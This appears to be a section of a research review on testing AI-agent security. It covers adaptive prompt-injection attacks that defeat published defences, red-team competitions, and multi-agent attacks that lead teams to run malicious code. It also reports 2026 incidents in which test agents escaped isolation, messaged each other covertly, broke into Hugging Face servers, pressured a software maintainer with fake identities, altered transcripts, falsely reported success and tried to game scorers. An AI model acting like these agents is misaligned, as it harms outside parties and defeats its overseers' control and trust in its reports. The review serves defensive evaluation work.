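| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist prompt injection. Even without Spotlighting, the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On GPT-5 Mini the attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so that test could not show whether either defence helped.

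Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two defences make the models no more robust. The results for three of the four models support this, but on GPT-5 Mini the adaptive attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% without it. The difference might disappear if the search were repeated, because it ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

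The results for MELON help to show how much an adaptive attacker gains from revising its attacks and how much from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of how it worked succeeded 95%. Most of the increase therefore came from trying attacks, observing the results and revising, so keeping the defence secret would have given little protection in this case.

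Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems that plan before they read untrusted text. In most of their scenarios the right plan does not depend on that text, so their attack would certainly have failed. They recommend testing such systems on tasks where the plan does depend on it. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, which is another reason for someone else to run that test.

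The 12 defences were not a random sample, so the results don't show what share of all published defences would fail. But they are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for static attacks is a poor predictor of the rate for adaptive ones. An earlier re-test supports this conclusion. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks in that re-test had a 50% success rate against eight defences.

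### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, but did not know whether it had a defence. Between them, they beat every challenge.

People and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program, and only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A company that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible should therefore recruit many attackers, but the contest is weak evidence that an individual expert beats a program.

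Counting successful submissions instead of beaten challenges gives a different impression. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The defence still let some attacks through, but it made success more than 20 times rarer. In another challenge, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Differences between participants could explain some of this, because these averages count beginners and experts equally.

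### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

A much larger competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform belonging to Gray Swan AI, a security company. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the agent was a clerk with access to patients' records. An AI system judged the attempts, and human experts decided appeals.

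More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. This can be reported in several ways:

- About 3.4% of attempts succeeded.
- The average success rate per user session was 12.7%.
- Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of rule violation that it faced.

The last result shows that none of the models reliably enforced its rules. The other results depend on who took part and how long they kept trying. None of them estimates how often criminals succeed, because the organisers chose the goals and paid people to reach them.

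The average also combines attacks through instructions hidden in material the agent read, which succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, with direct requests from the user, which succeeded in 5.7%.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours after a single query, and most did so on nearly all of them after 10 to 100 queries. The attacks were static, but the test was harder than one using a random sample of attempts because every attack had already worked. It measures how well a model resists an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks.

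*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a follow-up competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Every model failed at least sometimes, but reporting only that they are vulnerable would omit the range in attack success rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 of them for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5 and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

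### What carries over to teams

Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues tested teams of agents, but the high success rates they report are good evidence about the first step of an attack on a team. If the web reader in a purchasing team runs on one of the defended models, an attacker who can edit a supplier's page faces much the same task as in the re-test, and can probably make the web reader send a false message. The success rates are not good evidence about the attack's final result, because the attacker still has to get past the planner and the payer to steal money.

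Adding more agents with the same weak defence may not help much. If an attack has to fool three agents and fools each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds 86% of the time. At 10% per agent, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. But agents using related models may fail together, as in the earlier example of seven copies. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often carried over from one model to another, and that models from the same maker had similar weaknesses.

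*Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, the study of message filters in trained teams, more directly supports testing teams with adaptive attackers, because its filter looked almost perfect until the attacker retrained. For language-model teams, *The Model Knows Better* (2026) compares a single model with MDAgents, a team of agents that answers medical questions. The paper tests its defence against three attacks written with knowledge of the defence, and against two versions of an attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the answer. Each result comes from 100 cases.

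| Attack | Single model, undefended | Single model, defended | Team, undefended | Team, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attacks that target the defence | 21% to 49% | 5% to 14% | 19% to 52% | 3% to 13% |
| Adaptive, first version | 84% | 35% | 77% | 31% |
| Adaptive, second version | 54% | 29% | 64% | 27% |

The undefended team was not consistently safer or weaker than the single model. The defence helped the team and the single model by similar amounts, and adaptive attacks got past it more often than attacks that were only written with it in mind. The adaptive attacker had only five rewrites, whereas the search program that Nasr and colleagues used often needed dozens of queries, so an attacker with more rewrites might do much better.

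A full re-test of a team would also have to let the attacker adapt to the team's structure. The attacker might choose which agent to approach first, or how to word a message so that another agent passes it on. It may also learn less from each attempt than an attacker on a single agent, because it may see only whether the final payment arrived. Researchers should report whether the attacker saw every internal message or only the result, because seeing every message requires more access.

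### Attackers with unlimited budgets

Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is not secure in the way that encryption is.

One objection is that every defence fails against an attacker with unlimited resources. If so, testing against one cannot distinguish good defences from bad ones, and a company might discard a filter that would have stopped most of its actual attackers. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

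But some defences do not weaken with repeated attempts. The purchasing team's list of approved accounts, for example, blocks a fraudster's millionth false account number as surely as the first. The attackers in the re-test also had far from unlimited resources in practice. The search program stopped after 800 queries per scenario and rarely improved after the first 100 to 200. When it succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, which is within an ordinary criminal's means.

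The objection does show that a single success rate is not enough. Researchers can instead report success against the attacker's budget:

S(b) = scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within b attempts / all scenarios tested.

Suppose an attacker succeeds against defence A in 1% of scenarios on the first attempt and in 60% within 100 attempts. The figures for defence B are 5% and 10%. Defence A would be better for a team that permanently blocks a sender after one failed attack, and B would be better for a team that reads anonymous web pages all day. A test that allows only one attempt, or only unlimited attempts, would favour the wrong defence for one of these teams.

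Median query counts are a poor substitute for S(b). With MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the median was 13 queries, about the same as the 14 needed with no defence. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised it from 58 to 110. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so a defence that stopped all but the easiest attacks could have a low median even though its S(b) would also be low.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the effect of giving attackers more rounds. They ran 945 contests across 21 scenarios, with three language models attacking and three defending. The attacker could see earlier responses and change its approach, while the defender started afresh each round. Attack success rates were 0% to 1% when only the first round counted, and 7.9% to 16.8% when the attacker had 15 rounds.

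Some of this increase may come from repeated attempts rather than from adapting. An attacker with a constant 1% chance of success per round would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent rounds. To measure how much adapting adds, researchers can compare an attacker who sees earlier responses with one who gets the same number of attempts without seeing them.

The number of attempts is also only one of the limits on an attacker. Jain and colleagues found that pooling three attacking models produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful texts as the best single attacker, but used three times the budget. For a human attacker, the main limit may be working time or the risk of discovery. A useful report would therefore give the number of attempts, the computing power used, any human hours and what the attacker learned after each attempt.

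### What a test without successful attacks shows

Even the static result needs careful reading when no attack succeeds. If each of n independent attempts has a true chance p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 attack attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. A defence that fails on average once in every hundred attempts would still pass such a test about 5% of the time, though it gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

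The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose researchers try each of ten attack texts 30 times, and each text either always works against the defence or never does. They have 300 results but only ten independent observations, so the true share of such texts that work could be as high as 26%.

A test puts an upper limit on the success rate only for the kind of attack it uses. If a static attack never succeeds in 80 scenarios, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.7% for that attack. The static attack never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive one succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Running the static attack thousands more times would have given a more precise estimate of its own success rate, but would not have measured the model's vulnerability to the adaptive attack.

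### Reviews of published tests

Re-tests examine a few defences closely, while reviews look for common faults across many studies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* identifies three:

- Most tests use attackers who do not adapt to the defence.
- Tests report how many attacks a defence stops but usually not how much legitimate work it blocks.
- Researchers use tests of single agents to study threats to teams.

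The survey gives no counts for these faults, so words such as "most" rest on its author's judgement. The author narrowed 1,634 records to 116 papers and classified them without a second reader to check the results. Preprints from before 2025 generally needed at least 20 citations to qualify, and the search mostly missed company reports and talks at hacker conferences. The survey is therefore better evidence about well-known academic work than about how companies test their own defences.

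The re-test by Nasr and colleagues supports the first complaint, at least for the 12 defences they chose. The survey illustrates the second with a defence that stops 95% of attacks but has a 40% false positive rate, and calls it impractical. How impractical depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the agents in a team exchange 10,000 messages, of which 10 are malicious:

| | Messages | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
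| Malicious | 10 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 9,990 × 0.40 = 3,996 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 4,006 |

Fewer than 10 of roughly 4,000 alarms are real, or about one in 420. At a minute each, a person would need 67 hours to check them all. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would leave about 100 false alarms alongside the same 9.5 real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

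If the filter blocks messages automatically, false positives do more damage in longer tasks. If errors were independent, a filter with a 40% false positive rate would let through all five legitimate messages that a task needs only 8% of the time, compared with 95% for a filter with a 1% rate. A filter that seems acceptable for one agent may therefore be unusable in a team that needs many messages per task.

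Nasr and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. With no defence, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. With PIGuard, the filter that resisted their attacks best, it completed 39%. With PromptGuard, it completed 72%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 94% of the time.

The other review, by Baek and colleagues, examined 22 studies that carried out attacks on language-model agents and found that seven reported a concrete evaluation of a defence. Only six of the 22 tested teams of agents, and only two of those tested a defence.

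To qualify, a study had to carry out at least one attack and publish some of its materials, such as code or attack texts. The sample therefore consists mainly of attack studies and benchmarks, which often aim to reveal a weakness rather than fix it. The competition that Zou and colleagues report is one of the 15 without a defence evaluation. The figure of seven in 22 does not mean that two-thirds of proposed defences go untested. It also does not mean that the seven evaluations were good, as Baek and colleagues warn that they counted only whether the tests exist, not whether the attackers adapted.

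The choice of studies can also affect which gaps appear in a review. The survey lists ten security benchmarks and finds none that tests attacks that persist across sessions. Baek and colleagues list 11, including AgentLAB, which plants false memories in an agent and tests their effect in a later scenario. The two reviews agree more closely about teams, with each listing only one benchmark that tests them, though not the same one.

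Baek and colleagues also ask researchers to distinguish three results that papers often report under the same name. An attack may change what a model writes, change what an agent plans or does, or cause verified damage to the system around it. In the purchasing team, the three results could be a false sentence in the web reader's summary, an order to pay the wrong account, and the loss of the money.

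## Tests on real systems and reports of incidents

Researchers can't easily demonstrate verified damage with simulated tools, because a simulated payment, for example, moves no money. Some therefore attack software and machines that people use. Incident reports describe harm that occurred outside experiments. Both kinds of evidence are closer to real use than invented scenarios are, but researchers have less control over what happens and often see only part of it.

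### Agent software that anyone can download

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked teams of agents built with the open-source packages AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The teams ran with near-default settings and had working tools for browsing the web, opening files and running programs. The attacker controlled only a web page or file that the user asked the team to read. The attack imitated the status reports that agents send one another, and it succeeded if the team then ran the attacker's program. For safety, the researchers ran the tests in a laboratory and made the code-running agent leave a marker and stop instead of running the program.

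The table shows how often the main web-page attack succeeded. Each cell covers 60 runs, ten for each combination of two user requests and three versions of the false report.

| Team | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, coordinator with a task list | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, coordinator without one | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
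| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues summarise these results as averages of 45% to 64%, but some of the averages do not match the individual rates. For example, the four rates for AutoGen's fixed-order team average 76.5%, but the paper reports 58%. The rates for individual models are safer to cite.

The results are strong evidence that a team of agents can do what its members refuse to do. When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run the same kind of malicious program, it refused 72% of the time and never complied. Teams of agents using GPT-4o ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of cases. In one trial, an agent refused to write malicious code, so a second agent wrote some and a third ran it. In others, an agent recognised the code as malicious but still reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the code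 to be run.

Which model is more vulnerable can depend on how an attack reaches the team, so a company that tests only one route could choose the wrong model. In AutoGen teams whose coordinator kept a task list, GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini to a malicious file (97% against 35%) but less vulnerable to a malicious web page (58% against 88%).

Triedman and colleagues also tried three older prompt injection texts, which almost never worked. They conclude that their attack exploits a new weakness in how agents coordinate. The evidence for this weakness is good, but three fixed texts are a poor test of how well these teams resist ordinary prompt injection, as the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest. Triedman and colleagues' experiments also included no defences and no single agent with all the tools, so they do not show how much of the danger comes from having a team.

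The tests used real software, but without real users, files or company permissions. The success rates therefore apply to particular packages in their default state, running on models that their makers have since replaced. Coordinators still have to rely on reports from other agents, so the part of the finding about that reliance is more likely to last.

### Cars that share what they see

Researchers have also attacked teams of machines. In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors, such as a pedestrian behind a lorry. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023, presented at USENIX Security 2024) studies an attacker who takes part in the exchange and can make a false object appear at a chosen place or a real one disappear. The study included physical tests.

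Signatures cannot expose a participant that lies, so the proposed defence has vehicles share detailed maps of which spaces are occupied and checks the maps for contradictions. This requires at least one honest vehicle that can see the disputed area, so the defence cannot catch a lie about a space only the attacker can see, such as behind a lorry.

A false object does no harm unless it changes how a car drives. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) therefore extends the attack to cause unsafe driving. The attacker shifts the apparent positions of objects in real time, following a planned sequence and avoiding anomaly detection. The paper proposes a defence that looks for errors in individual objects, and argues that researchers should test the whole system, from sensors to driving.

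Testing perception alone can make the less dangerous of two attacks look worse. Suppose one attack fools the perception software 90% of the time, but only 5% of those cases lead to unsafe driving. A subtler attack fools the software 40% of the time, and half of those cases lead to unsafe driving. The first attack therefore causes unsafe driving 4.5% of the time and the second 20%.

### What realism costs

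Physical tests are slow and expensive, so researchers can repeat them only a few times. If a defended car withstands an attack in all five independent runs, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Simulated runs are therefore better for estimating how often an attack works.

A company may update a model or software package in a real system halfway through a study, and a later team may be unable to obtain the old version. Researchers can at least record the model and package versions, settings and date of every run. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different result comes from a better defence or from an update.

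An attack on a live service could harm its customers, so researchers need the vendor's permission. The vendor may exclude the most sensitive parts from testing, and companies that expect to do badly may be less willing to agree. Triedman and colleagues avoided the problem by running downloaded software themselves, but that meant they could not observe how a company had configured it.

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before they publish, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it. The published report may then describe a version no longer in use and leave out some technical details. Both make the work harder to check, but full details could help attackers target anyone who has not installed the fix.

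### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. The main outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

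About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

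The agents met the definition of a cooperative multi-agent system, although nobody had designed them as one. They divided up the work, agreed on conventions for pausing or vetoing an action, and assigned tasks. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, because the results might help the others.

Accounts of the agents' motive changed as the evidence grew. In late July, Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's own analysis, described models looking for the test's answers in the company's datasets. METR concluded in August that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the required data but, according to their recorded reasoning, assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)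 still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, but also describes the agents' attempts to satisfy the supposed check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents running on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

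In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, and cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind.

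| | Hugging Face incident | AISI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Allowed |
| Communication between separate runs | Not intended | Not intended |
| Number of runs | Tens of thousands (exact number withheld) | 122 |
| Runs with known unsanctioned activity | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | 10 |
| Problem with the tasks | Some were impossible | Some instructions made the task appear impossible |
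| First public disclosure | By Hugging Face, the victim | By AISI, which ran the test |

Both incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards, so neither indicates how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use. They do show that the behaviours can occur outside a scripted team test.

### Teams that form by themselves

A threat model usually states how many agents are on the team and which of them can communicate. In both incidents, the actual setup differed from the planned one. One of AISI's agents left public messages and reusable accounts, which agents in other runs found and used. These incidents strengthen the case of researchers who urged work on hidden communication before anyone had observed it in practice.

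Sharing changes the risk because one discovery is enough for everyone. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a particular weakness. If they are truly isolated, 1.2 of them will find it on average. If the first to find it tells the rest, the chance that all 1,200 learn of it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

The average number of agents that know of the weakness then rises to about 840. Testing agents individually would estimate the 0.1% correctly but would not reveal this danger.

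OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. Its monitors found that severe forms became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because other parts of the training could have had the same effect. The Decoder reports that METR recommends removing specific parts of the training data and observing how the behaviour changes, which would be a more direct test.

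Researchers can also check the isolation between runs by placing a harmless, unique marker in one run and searching for it in the others. If the marker turns up, information is travelling between runs, and researchers should not treat the runs' results as independent. Not finding the marker is weaker evidence that the runs are isolated, because agents may find a route that the marker did not take.

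### Harm without an outside attacker

The agents in these two incidents caused harm while trying to complete ordinary assignments from their principals. Nobody had taken control of them, whereas most experiments on compromised agents assume that an outsider has taken control of one. Those at risk included people who had no part in the tests.

A threat model can cover this case by treating the agent as a possible adversary, whatever the reason for its behaviour. Some of the usual assumptions about attackers then need to change. For example, a fraudster may give up when an attack costs more than it earns, but an agent with a large computing budget may continue for days without bearing the expense.

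Agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. It went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted a message telling it to. Triedman and colleagues found a similar weakness in teams of agents that accept false status reports, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found one in teams that mistake another agent's text for a user's instruction.

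Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued. Any defence that needed an honest majority would have failed, since about 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. Defences that trust the planning model would also have had difficulty, because the agents causing the harm made the plans. Limits that software enforces outside the agents do not depend on the agents' motives, though the incident shows that such software can also have flaws.

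### The test as part of the threat model

The test environment can affect what agents are able to do, though researchers tend to treat it as neutral. In the Hugging Face incident, the package server carried the agents' messages and gave them a route to the internet. A threat model for such a test should therefore list the services and credentials the runs share, the outsiders an agent could reach, and the people who can stop a run.

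A report of an incident should also describe the agents' tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence of a link between unsolved tasks and the behaviour, though agents with unsolved tasks may also have run longer and so had more time to find the board. AISI's results complicate the explanation, because some of its agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task.

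Scoring can make matters worse. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which draws on an October report by Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent received the same failing score whether it admitted that it could not solve a task or the scorer caught it cheating. Suppose success earns 1, admitting failure earns 0, and cheating goes undetected with probability s. If there is a penalty c for being caught, cheating pays on average when

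s > (1 − s)c.

With no penalty, it scores better on average than admitting failure whenever s is above zero. At s = 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.25 for admitting failure to score better. A test score does not itself change the model, so this reasoning applies mainly to habits the model learned from similar scoring in training.

The instructions given to agents are part of the test environment. OpenAI says that in the AISI runs, the agents knew which simulated networks they could attack and that several systems were out of bounds, but nobody had told them how they could use the open internet. AISI had seen no clear need for such instructions. It now plans tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has an intended solution.

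Safeguards affect what a test measures. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public product. But if the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, about 20 of 20,000 agents would still compromise infrastructure, and one may be enough if it can share what it finds.

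Incident reports also show how people respond, which most experiments leave out. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed message board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. They show that a working detector can still fail to prevent an incident if the people who receive its alerts do not recognise their importance.

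### Rates that depend on the denominator

The Hugging Face incident has no single participation rate. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, so the first two rows below use assumed totals.

| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents, if OpenAI launched 20,000 | 3.5% |
| All agents, if OpenAI launched 90,000 | 0.8% |
| The roughly 1,200 that used the message board | 58% |
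| The 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |

The last figure depends heavily on the influence of the board, or on the kind of agent that stays on it, so it does not predict what an agent would do without a board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing how many agents ran on each model in total, nobody can tell which model's agents were more likely to take part.

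AISI gives better figures. It reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates are still not fully reliable estimates of each model's behaviour, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Later agents also used what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

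Incident counts also depend on the unit used. The AISI case could be recorded in a database as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Financiarul relays a count of more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. Without a shared definition and a total number of runs, such a count cannot show whether incidents are becoming more common or companies are reporting more of them.

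### Who decides what outsiders see

Companies usually choose which incidents to publish. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News, a lawsuit by the state of California alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but made only 27 public. If the allegation is correct, about two-thirds of the incidents are missing from the public record, and the published ones may not be typical.

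Disclosure can also come in stages. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported a break-in, and updated it on 29 July and 26 August. A study relying on the early accounts would have given a different motive from the one METR later found. Researchers who cite an incident should therefore say which version of the account they used.

METR's investigation had more access than outsiders normally get, but it also had limits:

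- OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, apart from the cases it marks, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.
- The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- Their first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which would make the agents look more aggressive than average. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 chosen by whether the agent had used the message board.
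- The agents under investigation had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations that METR found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones could have escaped notice.
- The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It found errors in their work and expects that others remain.

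METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in its analysis. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI's report draws partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

These limits affect some conclusions more than others. Tens of thousands of surviving messages leave little doubt that the agents cooperated. Claims about why they cooperated rest on a smaller set of passages, which AI agents selected and investigators often could not check in full context.

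### Designing for the last incident

A detailed incident report can lead researchers to defend only against what happened, which may leave other routes open. OpenAI's first repair shows this risk. After agents overloaded the package server on 4 July, OpenAI's staff blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the server, which also erased an earlier message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate through the same server.

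Fixing that server perfectly would not have prevented the AISI incident, in which agents with permission to use the internet left their messages on a public site. OpenAI warns, "Future incidents may not resemble this one."

The same caution applies to tests that replay an incident. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had refined that monitoring after learning what the agents did, so the result resembles a test against a static attack that the defence's designers have already studied. The result would be more convincing if the monitor also detected incidents that played no part in its design, with a low false positive rate on ordinary work.

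Researchers can use one incident to design a defence and another to test it. For example, they could test a defence based on the Hugging Face incident against a reconstruction of the AISI case, with imitation websites and maintainers. They could then change one feature at a time, such as where agents leave messages, whether the task is solvable or which agent acts first, and measure when the defence stops working.
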